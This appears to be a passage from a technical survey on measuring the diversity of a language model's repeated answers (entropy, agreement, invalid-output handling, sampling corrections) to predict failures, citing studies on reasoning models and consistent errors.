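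The four answers contribute 0.52, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.31 bits, so the entropy is 1.79 bits. Entropy is zero when all answers agree and increases by one bit each time the number of equally common answers doubles. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, so 1.79 bits is 1.24 nats.

The number of distinct answers is the easiest measure to understand, but it counts an answer given once as much as a popular one. The majority share depends only on the most common answer. If the six valid outputs that did not answer 42 had given six different answers, the majority share would still be 45%, but the entropy would be 2.40 bits. The effective number is easier to interpret than entropy because a value of 3.10 means that the answers are about as spread out as an even split among three.

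Answer entropy is easy to confuse with token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Bahuguna found that token entropy averaged over a whole output mostly measures the model's uncertainty about how to word its reasoning, because the answer is only one of about 600 tokens.

### Grouping answers in free text

All four measures require deciding which answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and harder for sentences, which semantic entropy groups by meaning. In the procedure Kossen and colleagues describe, the program compares each answer in turn with the groups formed so far. If the answer and a member of a group imply each other, the answer joins that group. Otherwise, it starts a new one. The discrete version of the method then calculates entropy from the share of samples in each group, so it needs no token probabilities.

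Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples per question at temperature 1. They used a small model, DeBERTa, to compare short answers, and GPT-3.5 to compare full sentences. The entropy is too high if the judging model treats paraphrases as different answers, and too low if it groups answers with different meanings. The order of the answers can also affect the grouping, because a new answer has to match only one member of a group to join it and may differ from the rest.

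### How to count the invalid outputs

The evaluator should report the entropy of the valid answers next to the invalid share. For the example, this would be "1.79 bits over 11 valid answers; 5 of 16 outputs invalid (31%)", with the invalid outputs broken down by class. Three common alternatives compress this into one number. They are to drop the invalid outputs and not mention them, to treat them all as one extra answer, or to treat each as an answer of its own. Their entropies, in bits, differ most when there are many invalid outputs:

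| Sixteen samples | Invalid outputs dropped | Counted as one answer | Each counted as its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example: 11 valid, 5 invalid | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.85 |
| Two answer 42, 14 invalid | 0 | 0.54 | 3.88 |
| All invalid | Undefined | 0 | 4 |

Dropping invalid outputs before computing entropy hides how few valid answers may remain. A model that answers 42 twice and otherwise produces only invalid outputs gets the same entropy as one that answers 42 every time. If all invalid outputs are instead counted as one answer, entropy first rises and then falls as their share grows, so low entropy can mean either success or a complete failure to answer.

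Treating each invalid output as its own answer avoids that problem, but it can't distinguish a model that contradicts itself from one that ran out of tokens. In the example, if the model had been able to finish and the parser had read every answer, the five invalid outputs might all have ended in 42, and the entropy of the 16 answers would have been 1.50 bits. If all five had given new and different answers, the entropy would have been 2.85 bits. The true figure lies between these two, and treating each invalid output as its own answer always gives the higher one.

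Published studies handle invalid outputs differently. Bahuguna drops them, which made little difference because the parser found an answer in 99.5% of one model's outputs and 98.6% of the other's. Althoubi excludes answers outside the offered options from the diversity measures but counts them as wrong when computing accuracy. Counting them as wrong lowers Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 38.6% to 35.9%.

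Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, count missing answers as disagreement. They ask each question in seven reworded versions, once each, instead of repeating the same prompt, and compute the share of answer pairs that match. In one case, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no extractable answer twice. Four of the 21 pairs match (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the agreement is 19%. Excluding the two missing answers would leave four matches in ten pairs, or 40%. The rule prevents missing answers from inflating agreement, as Bao and colleagues intended, but it also makes a model that often fails to follow the required format look unsure of its answers.

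Lundy and colleagues instead score timeouts, failed generations and unparseable outputs as correct. Their tool draws more samples for questions that the model seems to get wrong, and they did not want formatting failures to trigger extra sampling. The rule suits that purpose, but it could hide problems that a model cannot solve, because a problem on which every output is invalid would score 100%. Invalid outputs are not always rare. On grid puzzles, the parser found no valid answer in 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's outputs.

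Even when entropy and the invalid share are reported separately, some problems may have too few valid answers for a useful entropy estimate. Althoubi excludes problems with fewer than four usable answers out of eight from one analysis of voting, and a similar minimum makes sense for entropy. Problems below the minimum should stay in the results, labeled "too few valid answers" and listed with their invalid share, because removing them would hide some of the most likely failures.

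Comparisons between models or settings should also check that the shares of usable answers are close. Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off only after checking that these shares differed by less than two percentage points. Studies should report the shares separately for each benchmark. Althoubi's text gives 92.9% as the lowest share for any model on any benchmark, but the detailed results show 91.0% for Olmo-3-Think-7B on AIME.

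### Errors from few samples

Entropy estimated from a few samples is usually too low. With n answers, the estimate is at most log₂ n bits, which it reaches when all the answers differ. This maximum is 3 bits for eight answers, 3.46 for the 11 valid answers in the example, and 4 for 16. A model that guesses evenly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a true entropy of almost 10 bits, but an estimate from eight samples can't exceed 3. Invalid outputs lower the maximum further. With only two valid answers, the estimate is at most 1 bit, however varied the model's answers would have been.

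Even well below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average, because some of the possible answers fail to appear. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an entropy of 2 bits, but eight samples give an average of 1.68. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy in statistics, adds

(m − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

where m is the number of distinct answers and n the number of valid ones. It raises the average in this case to 1.92 bits. In the 16-sample example it adds 0.20, for a total of 1.99. It does little when most of the possible answers are still missing. Eight different guesses at an AIME problem go from 3 bits to 3.63, which is nowhere near 10.

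The effective number of answers is also too low, because the sum Σ pᵢ² includes the chance of picking the same sample twice, which always counts as a match. Counting only pairs of different samples corrects this. In the example, 14 of the 55 pairs of valid answers match (ten pairs of 42s, three of 36s and one of 40s), so the corrected effective number is 55/14, or about 3.9, instead of 3.1. If no two answers match, the corrected number is undefined.

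The Good–Turing estimate, another standard tool, estimates the probability that the next valid answer will be one that has not appeared yet. It is the share of valid answers so far that appeared exactly once. In the example that is 1/11, or roughly 9%. If all the answers differ, the estimate is 100%, which indicates that the entropy mainly reflects the number of samples.

In *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) compute this missing probability from the model's token probabilities. In their example, a model has answered "vatican" (probability 0.48) and "vatican city" (0.32), so the remaining 0.20 belongs to answers it hasn't given. They tested the idea on 500 trivia questions with Falcon-40B-Instruct. The performance of the entropy measures depended on the number of samples, but the missing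 probability worked about as well with one sample as with more. However, the method suits short, direct answers. When a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first, any particular output has a probability close to zero, so the missing probability is close to 1 on every problem.

None of these corrections makes it safe to compare a problem that has 11 valid answers with one that has five. A simple solution is to compare both at five answers. Random sets of five from the example's 11 valid answers contain 3.05 distinct answers on average. A problem with four distinct answers among five valid ones is therefore more scattered than the example, even though the example also has four distinct answers in total.

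### The effect of temperature

Suppose a model answers in a single token, and at temperature 1 it gives 42 with probability 0.8 and 36 with probability 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.32 bits at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.92 bits at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the entropy is zero, even if the model cannot solve the problem.

If a model reasons before answering, no formula can convert an entropy measured at one temperature into its value at another, because the temperature acts on every token of the reasoning and changes the final answer only indirectly. Anyone who wants to reuse a cutoff from a study with different settings therefore has to check it on new samples.

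### Problems with several correct answers

Diversity can point to failure only if correct answers agree with each other. Kadavath and colleagues' programming tasks, which many different programs can solve, already showed what happens when they don't. Wang, Insulla and Montanari measured the effect directly in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026). They wrote 100 main puzzles with three to eight correct solutions each, such as finding a shortest path through a maze or combining four numbers to make 24. They gave each puzzle 100 times to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, removed all incorrect and invalid responses, and computed the entropy of the rest, which would have been zero if diversity came only from errors.

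Wang and colleagues divided each entropy by log₂ k, where k is the number of correct solutions, so a score of 1 means the model used all the solutions equally often. The average score was 0.29 for GPT, 0.48 for Claude and 0.45 for Gemini. A puzzle with four solutions and a score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit even though every answer is right. Scores also varied by puzzle type. GPT scored 0.02 on Sudoku puzzles and 0.45 on arithmetic, so no fixed allowance for variation among correct answers would work for every model and puzzle type.

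Normalization removes some of this diversity. For example, Wang and colleagues treat a − (b − c) and a − b + c as the same solution. When the solutions really differ, the evaluator can ask for something they have in common, such as the length of the shortest path instead of the path itself, or specify which solution to give, such as the smallest. If neither is possible, answer diversity is the wrong measure for that problem, and a program that checks each solution is a better choice.

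### Auditing the parser by hand

A parser can miss an answer that is there, which raises the invalid share, or pick up something that isn't the final answer, which usually raises the diversity by adding a spurious answer. To find both kinds of mistake, a person reads a selection of outputs and writes down the final answer in each, or notes that there is none, without seeing the parser's result or the reference answer. The evaluator then compares these notes with the parser's results.

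The test of a parser must be whether it extracts the answer the model gave, even if that answer is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 outputs by hand and reported that their parser succeeded on 98.7%, but they define success as a match with the "ground truth". If that means the correct answer to the problem, the figure mixes the parser's errors with the model's.

Their results still show why the audit should cover each extraction rule separately. The rule for boxed answers picked up a wrong value in 0.3% of cases, and the last resort, taking a number from the final lines, did so in 8.7%. The last resort handled only 4.2% of the outputs, or about 21 of the 500, so its error rate is based on about two mistakes. A purely random selection contains few outputs from the rare rules and classes, where most errors are likely to be. It is better to take a fixed number from each, perhaps 30,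 or all of them if there are fewer. If 30 outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 10%, by the same formula used for a run of failed samples.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the parser's failures to the models. In almost a third of these failures, the model gave an answer but buried it in thousands of tokens without a clear marker. That may be a fair complaint about the model's style, but such an output should count as valid once a person has found the answer if the test is whether the model can solve the problem.

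Answers that appear only once are worth checking, because parsing errors often produce them. In the 16-sample example, this means reading the output that was parsed as 7. If its final answer is actually 42 and the parser extracted a step number instead, correcting the error lowers the entropy from 1.79 to 1.44 bits.

After fixing the parser, the evaluator can rerun it on the saved outputs without drawing new samples. The next audit should use outputs that nobody has read, since the new rules will work on the ones that led to them.

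## How well answer diversity predicts failure

Most studies of answer diversity define failure as one particular answer being wrong, while others define it as the majority vote being wrong. Very few look at problems on which every sample is wrong, although only those problems could be unsolvable for the model.

### One wrong answer, a wrong vote, or no correct sample

The definition affects the score even when the outputs and the signal stay the same. Suppose a model answers five problems eight times each:

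| Problem | The eight answers | Correct samples | Majority vote | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All correct | 8 | Right | 0 bits |
| 2 | Five correct, three different wrong answers | 5 | Right | 1.55 bits |
| 3 | Two correct, four that share a wrong answer, two other wrong answers | 2 | Wrong | 1.75 bits |
| 4 | Six that share a wrong answer, two other wrong answers | 0 | Wrong | 1.06 bits |
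| 5 | Eight different wrong answers | 0 | Wrong | 3.00 bits |

Entropy predicts a wrong vote with an AUROC of 0.83 and a wrong single answer with 0.80, but it predicts having no correct sample with only 0.67. The last figure is low mainly because of problem 4, where the model mostly repeats one mistake. Entropy is therefore lower there than on problems 2 and 3, which the model sometimes solves.

Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al., whose AUROCs were close to 0.8, tested whether single answers were correct. Kadavath et al. did the same on trivia, but on programming tasks they counted a problem as solved if ten attempts had a better than even chance of including a correct program. Because this requires a pass rate of only 6.7% per attempt, it is the closest of these early tests to measuring whether a model can solve a problem at all. Entropy became less useful on this programming test as the models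 grew. For majority votes, Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding (2026), in which agreement among answers correlated only weakly to moderately with whether the majority answer was correct.

### Problems with no correct sample

Few studies directly compare problems that have no correct sample with the rest. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *REWIND* using token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. They drew 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each MATH-500 problem, averaged the entropy over each response, and grouped the problems by the number of correct responses.

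This average entropy detected individual wrong responses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.746. It was 0.371 nats in wrong responses and 0.177 in correct ones. On the 463 problems that had both correct and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher entropy 88% of the time.

Among wrong responses alone, however, entropy tended to be higher on problems the model solved more often. High entropy in a wrong response was therefore a sign that another attempt might succeed. Ding and colleagues apply this idea by finding a spike of uncertainty in a response and regenerating the text from just before it. When the model fails a problem it usually solves, it may have strayed from its usual reasoning and become unsure how to continue. On a problem it never solves, the wrong reasoning may be its usual reasoning, which would keep entropy lower.

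This comparison leaves out the correct responses, so it does not show that never-solved problems have lower token entropy overall. The never-solved group was also small, with at most 37 of the 500 problems, since the other 463 had at least one correct response. There seems to be no published equivalent comparison for answer entropy, though anyone could compute one from the records Althoubi released, which include the graded answer for every sample.

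On multiple-choice tests, such a comparison might even point the wrong way. Suppose a model can't solve 100 four-option questions. It guesses evenly among the options on 50 of them and always picks the same wrong option on the other 50. If it answers each question eight times, all eight guesses will be wrong about 10% of the time, so about five of the guessed questions will have no correct sample, along with all 50 of the others. About nine in ten of the questions with no correct sample would therefore have an entropy of zero, just like the questions the model always gets right.

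### Two entropies from the same outputs

The most detailed evidence on single answers comes from Althoubi, who tested eight open-weight models. Four are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off. The others are two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, and two sizes of Gemma-3. The 1,171 problems came from five benchmarks: MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, 90 AIME problems, 83 from AMC (the contests that qualify students for AIME), and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of many academic subjects. Each model answered every problem eight times, giving 74,944 samples in total.

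Answer entropy predicted failure well, with an average AUROC over the five benchmarks of 0.828 to 0.879, depending on the model. The AUROC never fell below 0.599 for any model on any benchmark. Althoubi also measured the entropy of the model's token probabilities at the point where it writes its final answer, but the AUROC of this signal averaged only 0.453 to 0.621. Testing it only on AIME would have been misleading for Olmo-3-Think-32B, because its AUROC was 0.803 there but 0.389 on MATH-500, where the model tended to be more certain of its answer tokens when it was wrong.

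The two entropies differ because a model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before writing it down. Suppose four samples reason their way to 42, 36, 40 and 7, and each finally gives its own answer a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%. The entropy at the answer is just 0.08 bits in each sample, but the entropy across the four answers is 2 bits. Information theory expresses the relation as

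H(answer) = average H(answer given the reasoning) + I(answer; reasoning)

H(answer), which answer entropy estimates, is the uncertainty about what the model will answer if it starts afresh. The average on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is complete, and it is the only part that answer-token entropy measures. The last term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which line of reasoning the model will take. When the reasoning largely determines the answer, nearly all the uncertainty is in this last term, and a single output can't reveal it.

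Agreement, the other measure of diversity in the study, worked somewhat less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. The evidence for the drop is modest, because agreement did better with reasoning off on only three of the five benchmarks.

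Althoubi also combined agreement with five other signals, fitting the weights on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. An evaluator who already has repeated samples therefore gains little from adding such signals.

These scores are for single answers, so they can't be applied to whole problems. Each reasoning model had 47 to 107 problems on which some, but fewer than half, of its samples were correct. For the models without reasoning, the range was 121 to 154. Majority voting was right on about 10% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14% for the others. Most of these problems would count as failures in a study of voting, even though the model produced the correct answer at least once. Some of those correct answers on the multiple-choice tests were presumably lucky guesses.

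### The ceiling set by guessing

The ceiling that lucky guesses put on the AUROC in multiple-choice tests follows from Althoubi's assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the chance that a guess is right, and K the share of questions it knows. Then

a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one. Under this assumption, every wrong answer is an unlucky guess. If the correct answer is one the model knew, a perfect signal always ranks the pair correctly. If the correct answer was also a guess, nothing in the output distinguishes the two, and the signal is right half the time. Known answers make up K/a of the correct ones and lucky guesses make up (1 − K)c/a, which gives

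highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, accuracy a is 0.386 and the chance rate c is 0.25, so the share of problems the model knows, K, is 0.136/0.75, or 0.181. Known answers therefore made up 47% of the correct ones, and lucky guesses made up 53%. The AUROC ceiling is 0.47 plus half of 0.53, or 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is 0.105 above chance and 45% of the possible gain of 0.235.

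On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and was easier for the model, the ceiling was 0.980 and the observed AUROC was 0.867, or 76% of the possible gain over chance. Guessing therefore explains much, but not all, of the poor result on GPQA-Diamond. The AUROC was at least 0.094 below the ceiling for all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark.

The ceiling depends on the assumption behind it. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would lower the true limit. The limit would be higher if the model repeated its mistakes. For example, if a model knew 38.6% of the answers and always chose the same wrong option on each of the other questions, none of its correct answers would be lucky, and a perfect signal could reach 1. But agreement would be useless in that case, because the model's answers would be unanimous on every question.

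### Hard for other models, or unsolvable for this one

High entropy may also mean that a problem is hard for models in general. Bao and colleagues tested this with eight open models, ranging from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, on 500 competition math problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. Excluding the model under test matters because its own mistakes would otherwise raise both the measured difficulty and, usually, the entropy.

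Bao and colleagues then computed rank correlations between this difficulty and several signals from the model under test. For semantic entropy over seven samples, the average correlation was 0.508 on E2H-AMC and 0.509 on HARP. At a correlation of this size, the higher-entropy problem in a random pair is also the harder one roughly two times in three. For token entropy averaged over the whole output, the average correlations were only 0.262 and 0.236. Semantic entropy was measured on four models per collection and token entropy on all eight, but this does not explain the gap, since the correlations for token entropy averaged 0.232 and 0.196 on the four models with both measures.

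A correlation of 0.51 is better than it looks, because the difficulty measure varies with which models' errors it is based on. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and correlated the two groups' error rates. The median correlation was 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. So on HARP, the diversity of one model's answers predicted the other models' errors about as well as one group of four models predicted the errors of another.

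The link between answer diversity and difficulty remained when Bao and colleagues counted only problems that the tested model answered correctly. The average correlation with difficulty was 0.437 for semantic entropy and 0.142 for token entropy. Among wrongly answered problems, the correlation for semantic entropy was 0.138. This result is more relevant to evaluating unsolvable problems, and it suggests that once a model has failed, the diversity of its answers is only weakly related to how hard the problem is for others. The correlation may be lower partly because most of the wrongly answered problems are hard, so their difficulty varies less.

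The MATH experiment in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* fits this pattern, since problems with higher difficulty grades drew more distinct answers. The study also trained a simple linear model to predict answer entropy from the language model's internal state after it read the question but before it wrote anything. Predicted entropy rose with the difficulty grade on MATH-500 and was higher still on AMC and AIME problems. Answer entropy can therefore be partly predicted from the question alone. The study draws more samples when predicted entropy is high, and these would be wasted if high entropy meant that the model could not solve the problem.

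A problem can be hard for models in general but still solvable for a particular one. Two of Bao and colleagues' examples with Qwen3-8B show that a single result can mislead. All eight models failed a question about a card on a checkerboard, but Qwen3-8B chose the correct option for two of seven reworded versions. That might have been luck, since guessing blindly among five options would get at least two of seven right 42% of the time. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the eight models to fail an easy question about a square root, but it answered all seven reworded versions correctly.

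An evaluator can separate general difficulty from a model's own limits by checking whether the model's entropy predicts its own failures better than those of another model with similar accuracy. If it predicts both equally well, it is measuring general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar check with models they had trained to predict their own success. They compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different data, and each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model.

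Switching to another model of similar strength will probably not help if a problem is hard for most models, but if only one model struggles with it, almost any other might solve it.

### Answers from partway through the reasoning

The entropy of a model's answers can fall even as the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose that partway through its reasoning, a model would give the correct answer, 42, with a probability of 40%, and the wrong answers 36 and 40 with a probability of 30% each. The entropy is 1.57 bits. If after the next step it would answer 36 with a probability of 90% and 42 with a probability of 10%, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

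In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy tracks correctness only if reasoning steps that lower the answer's entropy also raise, on average, the probability of the correct answer. They tested sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. The condition did not hold reliably for base models, which have only learned to predict text, but further training on solutions or by reinforcement learning generally strengthened the link between entropy and correctness. The link could weaken again on problems beyond the model's ability, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to identify.

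Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, measured answer diversity within a single reasoning trace. They had seven open models solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 0, then cut each model's reasoning wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a new thought. They had the model continue from each cut to a final answer, and computed the entropy of all its answers to each problem. For every model, the average entropy was lower on the problems it had originally answered correctly.

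Some of this gap may come from the method. Longer reasoning has more cuts, which allows more distinct answers and raises the maximum entropy from 3.3 bits with 10 cuts to 6.6 bits with 100. Models usually write more on harder problems, and the entropy formula does not adjust for this. Hammoud and colleagues also limited each continuation to 8,192 tokens, about half of what Qwen3-8B needed for an average AIME problem in Althoubi's study. If an output had no answer in the expected format, a second model picked the most likely number, which could add spurious answers on hard problems. On the other hand, the continuations share all the reasoning before the cut, so they probably agree more than fresh samples would.

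The experiment also shows that a model can give a wrong answer with high entropy to a problem it is able to solve. For one model, Light-R1-7B-DS, replacing the original answer with the most common answer among the continuations raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 13.3 percentage points, a net gain of four problems out of 30.

### What high diversity means for a single problem

An AUROC is not the probability that a flagged answer is wrong, because that also depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a cutoff flags 73% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.85. The table applies it to the error rates of Qwen3-8B in Althoubi's data, assuming that the cutoff works equally well in each setting:

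| Setting | Samples that are wrong | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, reasoning on | 4.3% | 14% |
| AIME, reasoning on | 27.8% | 58% |
| AIME, reasoning off | 80.6% | 94% |

On MATH-500, most flagged answers would be correct.

Even without an answer key, the sampled answers can put an upper bound on the pass rate. If a problem has only one correct answer and the parser works properly, the correct answer can't appear more often than the most common one. When 16 samples give 16 different answers, at most one is correct, and the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 26%. With eight different answers in eight samples, the bound is 47%. The bound is weaker on a four-option test, because eight samples spread as evenly as possible still include each option twice. Two answers could then be correct, and the bound is 60%.

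An evaluator who sees 16 different answers can therefore say that the model does not solve the problem reliably at these settings, and that the problem is probably harder than average for other models too. But this diversity doesn't show whether the model can ever solve the problem, because the same 16 answers could come from a model with a pass rate of zero or 10%. Ruling out a pass rate of 10% at the usual 95% confidence level takes 29 failures in a row, and confirming each failure requires a reference answer or some other check.

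## When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 36, but a model answers 42 in all 16 samples. The answer entropy is zero, the majority share is 100% and the invalid share is zero, just as they would be if every answer were correct. The error therefore can't be detected from the answers alone, and more samples would probably give 42 again.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines consistent errors by comparing a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a consistent error if the other 15 all have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. The model's pass rate on a problem with a consistent error could still be above zero, because 15 failures in a row only put its 95% upper bound at 18%.

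Tan and colleagues then measured how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones.

An AUROC near or below 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero. A correct answer can't have lower entropy, so the error can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half. If 92% of the correct answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is half of that, or 0.46. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, which is impossible if entropy is computed on the same samples used to identify the errors, so it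 was probably computed on a separate set.

The results for other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't fail on consistent errors by definition. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on consistent ones. The AUROC on consistent errors rose to 0.87 when a second model read the same answer and the detector combined the evidence from both models. Activations therefore contain some evidence of consistent errors, but detecting them this way requires access to a model's internals and a set of labeled examples.

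### How common consistent errors are

Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 400 errors and a larger one makes 200, and 100 are consistent in each case, the consistent share rises from 25% to 50%. This makes the larger model's errors harder to spot from the diversity of its answers.

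Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the problem on two hard benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, sampling each problem 50 times per run at temperature 1. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement among samples and a correct majority answer ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

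GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the lowest correlation on GPQA-Diamond. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. High agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, where the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 48% overall.

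GPT-4.1 was right even less often on AIME, where its majority answer was correct on only 17% of problems. But its average agreement there was 46%, compared with 89% on GPQA-Diamond. Its wrong answers on AIME were often scattered over many integers or unreadable by the parser. Agreement was also a better guide on AIME in general, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.59. On GPQA-Diamond, where the four options limit disagreement, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.38.

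The participants wrote their own prompts and did not log which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore reran 48 of the GPQA-Diamond questions with known versions from April 2025, drawing 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82%), although both models were right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

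### How often wrong answers coincide

Agreement counts right and wrong answers together. To study the wrong ones alone, Althoubi uses a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose the correct answer is 36, and eight samples give 36 twice, 42 four times, 40 once and 7 once. The six wrong answers form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and the four 42s form 4 × 3 = 12 matching pairs. The index is the fraction of pairs that match, 12/30, or 0.4. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same. The index can explain why a diversity signal fails, but it can't replace that signal because computing it requires a reference answer.

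Althoubi used it to compare Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in size or training can't explain the result. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
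| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If the mode made no difference, the chance of all ten comparisons showing a rise would be 1 in 1,024, though the comparisons are not fully independent. Random guessing can't explain the high values on the multiple-choice tests either, because wrong guesses spread evenly across the options would match only a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro.

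The index might rise simply because reasoning removes the easier errors and leaves problems with a tempting wrong answer. Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong answers on 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The median rise was 0.124, compared with 0.133 without this restriction.

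Reasoning also reduced the number of failures. The share of problems on which fewer than half the usable samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel out in the overall benefit of voting. For someone looking for unsolvable problems, however, turning reasoning on leaves fewer failures to find but makes the remaining ones more likely to look like successes.

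### Position habits and shuffled options

A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question may default to one letter. If it always picks B, its samples agree perfectly. An evaluator can detect this by shuffling the options between samples and comparing the chosen options instead of the letters. If there are four options and each appears as B equally often, a model that always picks B will choose each option equally often, and the entropy of its answers will rise from 0 to 2 bits. If the model consistently picks the same wrong option regardless of its letter, the entropy will stay at 0.

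Ding tested 48 GPQA-Diamond questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same majority answer in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Much of the agreement among a model's answers within a single order therefore depended on how the options were arranged. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, wherever the correct answer was.

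Shuffling also seemed to lower accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A tendency to avoid D doesn't explain this well, because each letter was correct for 12 of the 48 questions in the original order, so the tendency should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. The models may have memorized something about the original order, or the drop may be partly chance, since the confidence intervals for mini overlap.

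How much this matters depends on the model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Position habits also can't be the main cause of errors coinciding when models reason, because reasoning had the same effect on mathematics problems without answer options.

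### Training that narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train models to reason, may have the side effect of making them repeat the same wrong answer. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the outputs with correct answers more likely. This concentrates probability on fewer answers, even for problems where the most likely answer is wrong.

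Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights, score each altered copy and move the weights toward the changes that scored well. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the original model solved 106 problems that the model trained with reinforcement learning did not, and 24 that the model trained with evolution strategies did not. More than a quarter of the 106 had an answer entropy close to zero, meaning that the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

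The contrast also appeared when only one method failed. The reinforcement-learning model had low entropy on problems that only the evolution-strategies model solved. On problems that only the reinforcement-learning model solved, the evolution-strategies model's entropy was at least as high as the original model's. Reinforcement learning also increased the number of problems with no correct sample. It can therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable at a given number of samples while removing the variety in the model's answers that would have indicated the failure.

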